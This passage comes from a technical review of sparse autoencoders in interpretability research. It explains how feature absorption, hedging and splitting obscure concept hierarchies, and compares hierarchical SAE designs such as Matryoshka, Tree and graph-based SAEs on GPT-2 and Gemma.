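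Let $d$ be "animal" and $k$ be "bird". With separate latents, "bird" is never active while "animal" is inactive, so the right-hand side is 0. The left-hand side is 1 for perpendicular directions and positive at every angle except zero, so the condition fails and the two latents cannot both belong to an optimal dictionary. After absorption, the "bird" latent reaches 20 times its average while "animal" is inactive, and the left-hand side is 0.29, so the pair easily satisfies the condition.

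In the bird example, the left-hand side represents the fall in total activation when the "bird" latent's direction turns slightly toward "animal". If the latent absorbs a small amount δ of "animal", the "animal" activation on each bird falls by δ and the "bird" activation rises by about δ cos θ. Total activation therefore falls by about δ(1 − cos θ), and nothing offsets this reduction if the child is never active alone.

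A single exception can satisfy the condition. On an input that contains the child without the parent, the turned latent would wrongly add some of the parent to the reconstruction. The SAE could cancel this by changing its constant offset, but it would then have to raise the parent's latent on all the other inputs, which would increase the sparsity penalty by more than absorption reduces it.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from web text like the SAE's training data. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of the tokens. He found no violations among the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of these latents. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, and he still found no violations.

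This is what the theory predicts, but the check is not very demanding. Most pairs of latents are unrelated and would pass whether or not training had broken up any hierarchies. The cutoffs also exclude most of the SAE's latents, and the excluded ones are those for rare concepts. Few specific concepts, such as "labrador", account for even one token in 500 of ordinary web text. The first-letter experiments cover fewer concepts but are better evidence of absorption, because they start from a parent and child that the model is known to represent.

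The result shows that the absence of nested latents is not evidence that GPT-2 lacks nested concepts, because an optimal SAE would have no nested latents whether or not GPT-2 had such concepts. However, the condition describes an ideal SAE with no restrictions on its encoder, and trained SAEs may fall short of it. When Plascencia trained SAEs on 256 artificial features, the SAEs failed to recover some of the features but did not merge any parent with its child.

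### How this compares with long-branch attraction

Neither Chanin and colleagues nor Dorrell connects absorption with Felsenstein's result, so this comparison is a new argument. An SAE that reached its optimum would be, in Felsenstein's sense, an inconsistent estimator of the inputs on which each of the model's features is active. As data accumulate, its "animal" latent settles on 20% of inputs, although the feature is active on 25%, just as parsimony settles on the wrong tree in the four-tip example. Reducing sampling error doesn't help, because the optimum of each criterion is in the wrong place. Training runs that all reached the optimum would also give the same wrong result, much as bootstrap samples repeatedly give a tree that joins two long branches.

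With four tips, parsimony fails only if some branches are much longer than others, and its defenders point out that it finds the true tree over a wide range of branch lengths. The sparsity penalty favors absorption for any strict hierarchy, no matter how common the child is or what the angle between the directions is, as long as they differ. The penalty therefore has no comparable range of conditions in which it is safe to use for recovering parents.

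The bird example also differs from Felsenstein's because its data can't identify the true model. Felsenstein's characters contain enough information to identify the true tree, and likelihood finds it. In the bird example, the activity takes only three values, 0, $u$ and $u + v$. These could come from a parent feature and a child feature, or from two features that exclude each other, one for birds and one for all other animals. If the second model were true, the absorbed dictionary would be exactly right. No method that uses only the activity could tell the two models apart, so this case is closer to the mixtures that Matsen and Steel studied. The penalty favors the model whose features exclude each other.

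Two kinds of evidence can distinguish the explanations. The first is variation in the strength of "animal" that is independent of "bird". With this variation, the activity no longer lies on two rays, which shows that birds have a separate animal component. In the toy experiment, the parent's latent captured some of this variation, though the penalty still suppressed most of its activation. The second kind of evidence comes from intervention. Chanin and colleagues found that removing the "short" latent hurt the model's answer only because of the part along the S direction. This favors the hierarchical explanation, because the model was using a direction that "short" shares with other S words.

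### What remains of the parent

Absorption moves the parent's direction without destroying it, so the hierarchy may still be recoverable. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for mismatches between a latent's encoder and decoder. In the bird example, the "animal" latent's encoder subtracts the bird direction, but its decoder does not contain it. The "bird" latent's decoder contains the animal direction, but its encoder does not. Together, these mismatches identify the parent latent. They present this as possible future work and warn that such mismatches can have other causes.

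Similar decoder directions are another clue that absorption has occurred. After absorption, the directions for "animal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.71. Two children that have absorbed the same parent, such as "bird" and "fish", have a cosine of 0.5 if the parts specific to each child are perpendicular.

These similarities are much weaker for "short". Its cosine of 0.12 with the parent's direction still stands out, since unrelated directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02. But two S words with the same proportions would have a cosine of only about 0.014, too small to notice. If every S word had its own latent and the parent's latent had disappeared, comparing pairs of latents would reveal very little.

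Averaging the children's directions could recover the parent's direction, because the part they share remains while the rest tends to cancel. The average of five children like "bird" has a cosine of 0.91 with the parent, but it would take about 300 children like "short" to reach 0.9. The researcher would also need to know which latents to average, and that grouping is part of the hierarchy the method is meant to find.

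A second SAE might find the groups by itself. Chanin and colleagues point to earlier work that trained one SAE on the decoder directions of another. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". "Starts with E" is the kind of parent that absorption hides. However, the second SAE is also trained to be sparse, so its training also favors absorbing any parents nested among the parts it finds.

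## Choosing the sparsity level and the dictionary size

Before training an SAE, a researcher chooses how many latents it has and roughly how many can be active on one input. Absorption can hide a parent concept even when both choices are sensible, and poor choices add other errors. An SAE that is too sparse or too small mixes several concepts in one latent, while one that is too large replaces broad concepts with narrow ones.

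### When the code is too sparse

Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice. They train SAEs at several L0 values, plot L0 against reconstruction error, and prefer the type of SAE that reconstructs best at a given L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that this comparison can favor SAEs that learn the wrong features.

They generated synthetic activity from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations between them. On average 11 features were active at once, so the true L0 was 11. They trained SAEs with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch, rather than the exact number for each input. With L0 set to 11, the SAE recovered every feature. With L0 at 18, many latents were still correct but others mixed several features. With L0 at 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most common features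 were the worst.

The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. A second SAE, built with the 50 correct directions and limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so anyone choosing the SAE with the lower error would have rejected the correct one.

For example, suppose "wings" and "feathers" appear together in half of all inputs and each appears alone in a tenth, so the true L0 is 1.2. Both features have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. If the SAE can use only one latent per input, the correct dictionary misses one of the two features in half of the inputs, for an average squared error of 0.5. Turning the "wings" latent 42 degrees toward "feathers" cuts the error to about 0.05, because that latent now covers both features when they occur together. But when the input is a bat, which has wings and no feathers, the SAE reconstructs it as 0.55 of "wings" and 0.50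 of "feathers".

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for two features that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it in small steps that each reduce the error. In an experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution, set L0 to 1.8, and found that training mixed the features.

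Each latent adds in features that are positively correlated with its own feature and subtracts those that are negatively correlated. A latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". This could distort a hierarchy drawn from the latents' directions. "Bird" and "fish" are siblings in the hierarchy, but they seldom describe the same animal, so their latents would point further apart than the features do. "Bird" and "nest" would look more closely related than they are because they often occur together.

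### Finding a better L0

In a real model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that doesn't require it. Mixed latents share ingredients, so their directions should overlap more than those of clean latents. For an SAE with $h$ latents, the measure averages the overlap over all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(w_i, w_j) \rvert$$

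The researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the 50-feature experiment, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

For SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect known concepts from a few latents. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most SAEs in use are too sparse.

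$c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0. There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. In another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents cleaner and others more mixed. Benchmark scores are an imperfect check too. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined the standard SAEBench suite and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its metrics.

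If L0 has to change during training, lowering it is safer than raising it. In the 50-feature experiment, an SAE whose L0 started at 20 and came down to 11 found the correct features. One whose L0 started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many of its mixed latents.

Even setting L0 to its true value does not rule out absorption in a strict hierarchy. In the earlier bird example, "animal" is active on 25% of inputs and "bird" on 5%, so the true L0 is 0.30. At that setting, a BatchTopK SAE with separate latents reconstructs every input exactly, but an SAE with absorption does so with an L0 of 0.25. As with TopK, absorption gives the lower error if the SAE can use the spare 0.05 to reconstruct anything else better.

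The problem would not show up in $c_{\text{dec}}$ either. Absorption makes the directions of a parent and its children overlap, but 32,768 latents form about 537 million pairs, and a parent absorbed by 100 children would affect only about 5,000 of them.

### Small dictionaries mix features

Mixing also occurs when the SAE has too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by adding some of the other feature to that latent.

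An SAE with a single latent was trained on a nested parent and child with the same frequencies as "animal" and "bird". The latent pointed mostly along the parent but included about a quarter as much of the child. A calculation gives nearly the same ratio. If the latent points exactly along "animal", it misses the bird part in 5% of inputs, for an average error of 0.05. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the latent contains 0.24 of "bird" for each unit of "animal".

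A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this. Birds are always animals, so the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as a correct "animal" latent. A researcher might reasonably label it "animal", but turning it up to steer the model would also push the model toward birds. Hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so looking for mismatches between them, which might reveal absorption, would not reveal hedging.

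To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. Any old latents that had contained parts of the newly represented features should then lose those parts. They measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected by chance. All the SAEs they tested, which had 128 to 65,536 latents, showed some hedging, but it was much worse in those with 4,096 or fewer.

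In one case, a single added latent came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for these and other links. This broader latent had apparently contained part of the narrower concept until that concept got its own latent.

Absorption tends to get worse as the dictionary grows, but shrinking it to reduce absorption increases hedging. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small dictionaries inside a larger one to preserve broad concepts, have the same trade-off.

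### Large dictionaries split concepts

As a dictionary grows, its broad latents tend to split. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from earlier work. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters within base64.

Dorrell showed that when an SAE has unlimited latents, this splitting ends at the optimum only when each ray of data has its own latent. If two latents are active on an input, a new latent pointing straight at that input's activity can reconstruct it equally well with less total activation, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined. The loss is therefore lowest when each input activates at most one latent. Inputs within a distance λ of the offset need no latent. When the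 penalty is very weak, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

The bird example has two rays. But if the strength of "animal" varies from bird to bird, each strength combines with "bird" in a different proportion and creates a new ray. This variation could reveal a separate animal component, but it leads to more splitting when the dictionary is large enough. New data would keep adding rays, so the optimal dictionary would keep growing instead of converging on a fixed set of concepts.

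Large dictionaries can also combine concepts that are not nested. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes in three colors. An SAE with six latents can represent each color and each shape separately, using two latents per input. An SAE with nine latents can instead represent each combination, such as "blue square", with a single latent. If the color and shape directions are perpendicular and each have strength 1, the total activation falls from 2 to 1.41. This larger SAE has no latent for "blue" or "square", although the model may represent both.

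Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of concepts, one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. They compared eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two trained on Gemma. When they copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had.

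Leask and colleagues found that large SAEs were more complete than small ones, but their latents were not atomic. A second SAE, trained on the directions of the first, split "Einstein" into simpler parts, and such parts often resembled latents from smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. They leave open whether a canonical set of features exists. A parent or child concept may therefore be missing from a hierarchy because of the SAE's size, not because the model lacks it.

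### When recovery is guaranteed

Some theorems do guarantee recovery, under assumptions that a strict hierarchy breaks. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study an SAE with no offsets or sparsity penalty whose decoder is its encoder transposed. They prove that it recovers the true features if four conditions hold:

- The features are active independently and equally often.
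- They are so rare that almost no input contains more than one.
- No two directions point even partly the same way.
- The SAE has at least as many latents as there are features.

If the number of latents equals the number of features, this is the only optimal solution, apart from the order of the latents.

When several features are active together, their directions can interfere. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Their true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

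Strict hierarchies break the first two conditions. A child is not independent of its parent, and every input with a bird also contains the parent feature, so it has at least two features no matter how rare birds are. Cui and colleagues treat a broad feature such as "blue" as a combination of "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". Their theorem can then cover the three specific features, which do not overlap, but it cannot also cover "blue". They suggest that this partly explains absorption.

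Nelson and colleagues aim for the weaker guarantee that two training runs give nearly the same latents and activations. They propose three changes to a TopK SAE. The first allows negative activations, so one latent can represent both directions along a line. The second adds a loss term that keeps latents close to perpendicular if they are likely to be active together. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps.

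They prove that runs will nearly agree if reconstruction is accurate, the directions are close enough to perpendicular, and the activations are varied enough. The last condition requires, among other things, that every latent has pairs of inputs that share it and no other active latent. A child latent such as "bird" fails this if its parent "animal" has a separate latent, because any two inputs with birds also share "animal".

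However, the condition applies to the SAE's latents, not the model's features. After absorption, the only latent two birds share can be "bird". The theorem could therefore apply to an SAE that hides the parent, and would then show that different runs hide the parent in the same way.

The table shows how much the sets of active latents overlapped between runs, as a share of all latents active in either run. Each row adds one change to the row above. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions with no hierarchy. Pythia-160M is a small language model, and DINOv2 is the image model mentioned earlier.

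| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 11.3% | 39.8% | 51.9% |
| Negative activations allowed | 48.7% | 63.1% | 52.4% |
| Directions kept nearly perpendicular | 48.7% | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| Five-step encoder | 99.7% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

With all three changes, the runs agreed almost perfectly on synthetic data, but on both real models they agreed less than standard TopK runs did. That version had the lowest reconstruction error on both real models, so accurate reconstruction did not make the runs agree. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining difficulty comes from training.

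### Good reconstruction without the features

The largest controlled test of recovery with nested features had the most discouraging result. Plascencia placed 256 features in 64 dimensions and grouped them into 128 pairs. In a chosen fraction of the pairs, the second feature could appear only with the first. Features outside these nested pairs were each active on one input in 32, which gives an average of eight active features per input when no pairs are nested. The test used standard ReLU SAEs.

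Plascencia counted a feature as matched if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Full recovery required matching all 256 features. A latent counted as a merge if it closely fit a combination of two features, as absorption would produce. The main experiment covered ten combinations of nesting, penalty strength and dictionary size, with 20 training runs for each. None of the 200 runs recovered the full dictionary or merged a pair of features.

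| Pairs nested | Penalty λ | Latents | Features matched | Median best cosine | Density relative to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.58 | 15.3 times |
| Half | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.47 | 13.2 times |
| Half | 0.001 | 256 | 0.1% | 0.57 | 12.8 times |
| Half | 0.003 | 256 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 19.0 times |
| Half | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.58 | 20.1 times |
| All | 0.01 | 256 | 0.0% | 0.47 | 27.9 times |
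| Half | 0.001 | 512 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 9.9 times |

*Seven of the ten combinations, averaged over 20 runs. Density is the share of latents active on an input, compared with the share of features that were truly active.*

Yet the reconstruction was nearly perfect, with an average squared error of at most about 0.1% of the average squared length of the activity. The SAEs used far too many latents to achieve this. With no nesting, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on a typical input, although only eight features were. That count includes even minute activations, but it helps explain the result, because more than 100 active latents can rebuild almost anything in a 64-dimensional space without matching the true features.

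Recovery failed just as completely without nesting, so nesting cannot be the main cause of the failure. The results were slightly worse when most pairs were nested, but nesting also made the child features rarer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Doubling the number of latents helped more than any change in nesting. The strongest penalty gave a denser code than the weaker ones, so raising λ does not always lower L0.

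Plascencia also checked whether the SAEs needed more training. For the penalty with the best alignment, doubling the training raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches, the usual practice, reached a similar plateau about 64 times faster, and Plascencia used it for 3,300 more runs covering all 165 combinations in the original plan. These runs also produced no full recoveries and no merges, although a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features.

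The study used one random set of feature directions and one type of SAE, without the techniques that many researchers use to revive inactive latents. It also used eight active features in 64 dimensions, which is far from the extreme sparsity that Cui and colleagues' theorem requires.

### What the loss rewards and what training finds

These results may not contradict the evidence for absorption, even though the loss favors merging a parent with its child and thousands of runs on nested features produced no merges. The calculation in the bird example is for the best possible solution, and training may stop at a different one. This problem doesn't arise in Felsenstein's four-tip example, because anyone can score all three trees and find the one that needs the fewest changes.

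Plascencia draws only a limited conclusion from the missing merges, because the known optimum is for two features and assumes the best possible activations for every input. The experiment used 256 features and a simple encoder that had to calculate the activations in one step. The trained SAEs may have missed the minimum of their own loss, or that minimum may be different with so many features.

Training did reach the predicted solution in the toy absorption experiments, which had only four features in 50 dimensions. Language models are probably at least as crowded as Plascencia's data, yet absorption appeared in every SAE in the first-letter experiments. Those experiments are more relevant to real models than Plascencia's synthetic runs, so the absence of merges in the synthetic runs is no reason to stop worrying about absorption.

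An SAE could have a low absorption rate without having recovered the concept. The first-letter measure requires one dominant latent, so an SAE that spread "starts with S" over dozens of latents, as Plascencia's SAEs spread their features, could score close to zero.

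## Feature extractors that build in a hierarchy or use another simplicity measure

A sparsity penalty hides a parent concept because it discourages activating the parent's latent on inputs where a child's latent could represent that concept too. Several newer designs weaken or remove the incentive to leave the parent's latent inactive. Most assume something about how parents and children are related, and if that assumption is false, they can also produce a wrong hierarchy.

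### Training broad latents to work alone

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in order and trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest contains only the first latents, the next adds some more, and the largest contains them all. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require each dictionary to rebuild the input without help from later latents. Apart from a term that revives inactive latents, the loss is

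$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes.

In the bird example, suppose that "animal" comes first and that the two nested dictionaries contain one latent and two.

| | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Error, first latent only | 0.05 | 0.10 |
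| Error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Summed activation, first latent only | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Summed activation, both latents | 0.300 | 0.271 |

Without absorption, the first latent misses only the bird part of each bird. With absorption, it doesn't fire on birds, so it misses the animal part too and the error rises by 0.05. Absorption still lowers the summed activation by 0.079 over the two dictionaries. But each unit of activation adds 2λ to the loss that Dorrell uses, so with a λ of 0.01 the lower activation reduces the loss by only 0.079 × 0.02, or about 0.0016. That is less than the rise in error, so separate latents now have the lower loss.

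Bussmann and colleagues compared standard and Matryoshka SAEs on an artificial tree of 20 features. The standard SAE's parent latents stopped activating when a child feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed active. They also trained SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, but in an SAE with 1,000 latents the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact alongside the specific ones.

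On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the model's activity (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

But the small dictionaries bring back hedging. In the bird example, if the one-latent and two-latent errors count equally, the best first latent contains about 0.12 of "bird" for each unit of "animal", half as much as in an SAE with a single latent. With several children, the parent's latent would contain a little of each, and the latent for "bird" would have to cancel the "fish" component of the parent's latent. This may be why Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, found that Matryoshka SAEs trained on a synthetic tree pushed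 siblings' directions apart.

More seriously, the order depends on how much error a latent removes, which may not match how general its concept is. Suppose the bird part is three times as strong as the animal part. If "animal" comes first, the one-latent dictionary has an error of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. If a joint latent for birds comes first, the error is 0.20, all of it from the other animals. The "animal" latent then comes second and covers only animals that aren't birds, so absorption returns, and the child ranks above its parent.

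This could matter for words like "short", where the part specific to the word was about eight times as long as the S part. If a dictionary had room for only one of the two, the same arithmetic would favor the word over "starts with S" whenever the word made up more than about 1.5% of S words. The smallest dictionary for Gemma had 2,048 places, so there was room for both. But two latents that enter at the same dictionary size always appear together, and nothing in the design stops one from absorbing the other. The low absorption rate on first letters suggests that this was uncommon there, but it is less informative about concepts whose parents are rare or weak.

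Li and Ren's *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization* changes the penalty instead, dividing the latents into five groups and reducing the penalty exponentially from group to group. In the bird example, absorption no longer lowers the loss once the penalty on the parent's latent is below 41% of the penalty on the child's. For "short", the threshold is about 6%, so a reduction that protects one parent may be too small for another. The parent's latent also has to end up in the group with the lower penalty.

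### Choosing latents one at a time

A standard encoder computes all its latents in one step. Costa and colleagues replaced it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects them in sequence. It finds the latent whose direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, which is always perpendicular to the direction just used.

The design assumes that directions at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while siblings may overlap. This is close to Park and colleagues' geometry if the child's latent represents only what the child adds to its parent. On a synthetic tree of 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each, Costa and colleagues found that only the matching pursuit SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarity among siblings. It succeeded when siblings overlapped slightly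 or moderately but failed when they overlapped heavily. On four image models, it also reconstructed more of the activity than other SAEs at the same sparsity.

But selecting latents in sequence doesn't by itself prevent absorption. Suppose the dictionary contains "animal" and the joint direction for birds. For a bird, the joint direction scores 1.41 and "animal" scores 1, so the algorithm picks the joint latent. That leaves nothing to explain, so "animal" does not activate. A dictionary with separate latents needs two steps. If the number of steps is limited, absorption frees a step for another feature, just as it frees an active latent in a TopK SAE. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports more absorption in matching pursuit SAEs than in ordinary TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

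The algorithm can also produce a broad concept where none exists. Suppose "red" and "square" are perpendicular, and an unrelated third concept lies between them, with components of 0.8 along "red" and 0.6 along "square". A red square scores 1 for each of the true concepts and 1.4 for the unrelated one, so the algorithm picks the unrelated one first. It then adds a correction of 0.16 along "square", which leaves a squared error of 0.014. Reading the order of selection as levels of a hierarchy would put the unrelated concept at the top. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the search is greedy and that their assumption may fit poorly where concepts are flat, entangled or categorical.

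### Making children depend on their parents

Other designs build the inclusion rule into the SAE, so that a child's latent cannot be active unless its parent's is. Muchane and colleagues attach a small SAE to each latent of an ordinary top-level SAE. Each small SAE has 16 or 64 sublatents and works in a space of four or eight dimensions. It runs only when its top-level latent is active, and then only one sublatent contributes. An extra loss term trains the top level to reconstruct the input by itself.

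They trained this design, the H-SAE, on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text in many languages. It reconstructed the activations better than a TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents, and showed less absorption on first letters. It also shared more latents between translations: between the eight most active latents for an English text and the eight for its French translation, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 differed, compared with 9.8 for the TopK SAE.

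This design assumes that a hierarchy has two levels and that a parent's children exclude one another. If an animal is both a labrador and a guide dog, only one of those sublatents can be active. A concept with two parents needs a copy under each. Sublatents also don't take up any of the limited places at the top level, so training can use one for any concept that reduces the error when the parent is active, even if that concept is not a special case of the parent. In Muchane and colleagues' examples, "divorce" sits under "marriage" and "Stanford" under "Bay Area", though neither is a kind of its parent.

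Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE arranges the latents of a single dictionary in a tree with two or four layers. Each latent either has a parent in an earlier layer or is attached to an imaginary root, and the model sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the earlier layers must also reconstruct the input without the later ones. The zeroing rule makes absorption harder because an "animal" latent that was inactive on birds would also turn off its own "bird" child. The rule would not constrain a "bird" latent attached to the root in this way.

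Because the design enforces inclusion, a researcher will always find it, even in a model without a hierarchy. Cao and colleagues argue that inclusion is weak evidence of a hierarchy in any SAE. One latent they examined was active on about 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet most of the latents with a clear meaning counted as its children. Another responded to time words such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children were also about time, but a third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was weakly active on those words too, which was enough to satisfy the inclusion rule.

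They therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect when the child is active and take the probe's direction, $d^*$, as the true direction of the child concept. The parent's and child's decoder directions, $d_p$ and $d_c$, must both align with it:

$$S = \min\big(d^{*\top} d_c,\; d^{*\top} d_p\big)$$

This gives the political latent a low score under "time". Inclusion is still necessary because alignment also produces false positives. For example, a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligned better with the probe for "Monday" than the time latent did.

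The condition can also reject a true parent, depending on the probe. In the bird example with separate latents, a probe that points from the average of all other inputs to the average bird gives a score of 0.62. A probe that separates birds from everything else as cleanly as possible points along $v$ alone, because other animals also contain $u$. The parent's direction is then perpendicular to the probe, so the score is zero.

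Cao and colleagues prove, for one parent and one child, that minimizing their loss avoids a parent unrelated to the child. Either both latents help represent the child concept, or the parent's latent represents it alone. Their approximate formula gives the lowest loss in the second case, where the supposed parent is really the child. Having several different children would push the parent's latent more toward representing what they share, but the proof does not cover that case.

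In GPT-2, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and many more of their parent–child pairs satisfied both conditions. The second comparison somewhat favors Tree SAEs, because Cao and colleagues designed them to meet those conditions. Some of their links still violated the reconstruction condition.

A parent latent in a Tree SAE may have many children because its concept is common or hard to reconstruct, rather than because the concept has many kinds. During training, the algorithm moves inactive latents to parents with a large accumulated error, which are those that are active often or reconstruct poorly.

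### Rebuilding a parent from its children

In the H-SAE and the Tree SAE, a child's latent adds detail to its parent's. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) instead treat the children as a replacement for the parent. They train four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and link each latent to one in the next smaller SAE to form what they call a feature forest. They treat feature splitting as evidence of a hierarchy, while other researchers treat it as a defect.

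Training alternates between updating the latents and updating the links between parents and children. Every 5,000 steps, the method assigns each latent a parent, the most similar latent in the next smaller SAE. Between these assignments, an added loss penalizes any difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's. Training also randomly replaces parents' contributions with their children's at a rate of 5%.

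For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained four separate SAEs on the same activity from Gemma-2-2B and then linked them by the same similarity rule. In the feature forest, a child's activity predicted its parent's activity better, and a language model judge accepted more of the links as hierarchical. The largest SAE also scored better on absorption (0.922 compared with 0.844, where 1 is best), with almost the same reconstruction. The forest did not guarantee inclusion, since a child could be active without its parent.

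The rule that a parent equals the sum of its children cannot hold exactly in a simple hierarchy. Suppose that "animal" has five equally common children. Each child combines the shared animal part with a part of its own, which is equally long and perpendicular to both the shared part and the other children's own parts. A single parent direction can then match at most 60% of the children's squared length. The rule does hold exactly when a parent has a single child that copies it. If the model's concepts do not split as the design assumes, the loss favors chains of near-duplicates, which look like levels of a hierarchy but represent one concept several times.

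The algorithm also fixes the number of links in advance. At each update, it leaves the least similar 20% of latents without a parent and links the rest. With these dictionary sizes, it produces roughly 23,000 links whether or not the model's concepts form a hierarchy, much as parsimony always returns a tree.

### Allowing more than one parent

All three designs with explicit links give a latent at most one parent. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, the feature forest and the Tree SAE, on artificial data in which eight features had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. Each design identified the correct parent for only two of the eight single-parent features, and neither identified both parents of any two-parent feature. The restriction to one parent explains the second failure but not the first. The feature forest had found 23 of the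 24 features, so its main difficulty was linking them, whereas the Tree SAE had found only 10.

Shen and colleagues' alternative, the Adaptive Graph SAE, compares whole sets of parents. A set qualifies if all its members are usually active when the child is, their combined contribution resembles the child's, and the child improves the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieve. The reconstruction requirement excludes the near-duplicates that a feature forest can reward. The set must also beat smaller sets and other candidates by a margin. The method then uses the graph to move absorbed content from children back to their parents, and repeats the search for links. On the artificial data, it recovered all 24 parent sets.

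On Gemma-2-2B, it left about 65% of latents with no links, and 24% of those with a parent had more than one. One latent, for appellants in legal cases, had three parents. These responded to appellate expressions, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to litigation. All three were active on 91% of the tokens that activated the child.

The method's resemblance test gives a score of at most zero to a child whose direction is perpendicular to its parent's, such as $v$ under $u$. If the child's latent contains the joint direction and the parent stays active, the score is 0.5. The method thus seems to find a link only when the latents overlap, whereas matching pursuit assumes that they don't.

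### Counting bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed description length as a way to choose among SAEs. Their two-part code consists of the latent activations for every input and the decoder that turns them back into the model's activity. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data nearly all of the cost comes from the activations. If each active latent needs $B$ bits for its strength, and the dictionary has $D$ latents, the cost per input is at most about

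$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

With the GPT-2 SAE that has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, describing each token takes 1,405 bits if each latent's strength is sent with seven bits. Sending the model's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text has an L0 of 1 but needs 13,993 bits, because identifying the right latent takes so many. Minimizing description length therefore limits the splitting that sparsity alone encourages.

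Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The SAE whose latents represented pen strokes gave the shortest description. Sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits, and denser ones had latents that resembled small fragments. These data have no known concept hierarchy, so the test does not show whether the criterion preserves parent concepts.

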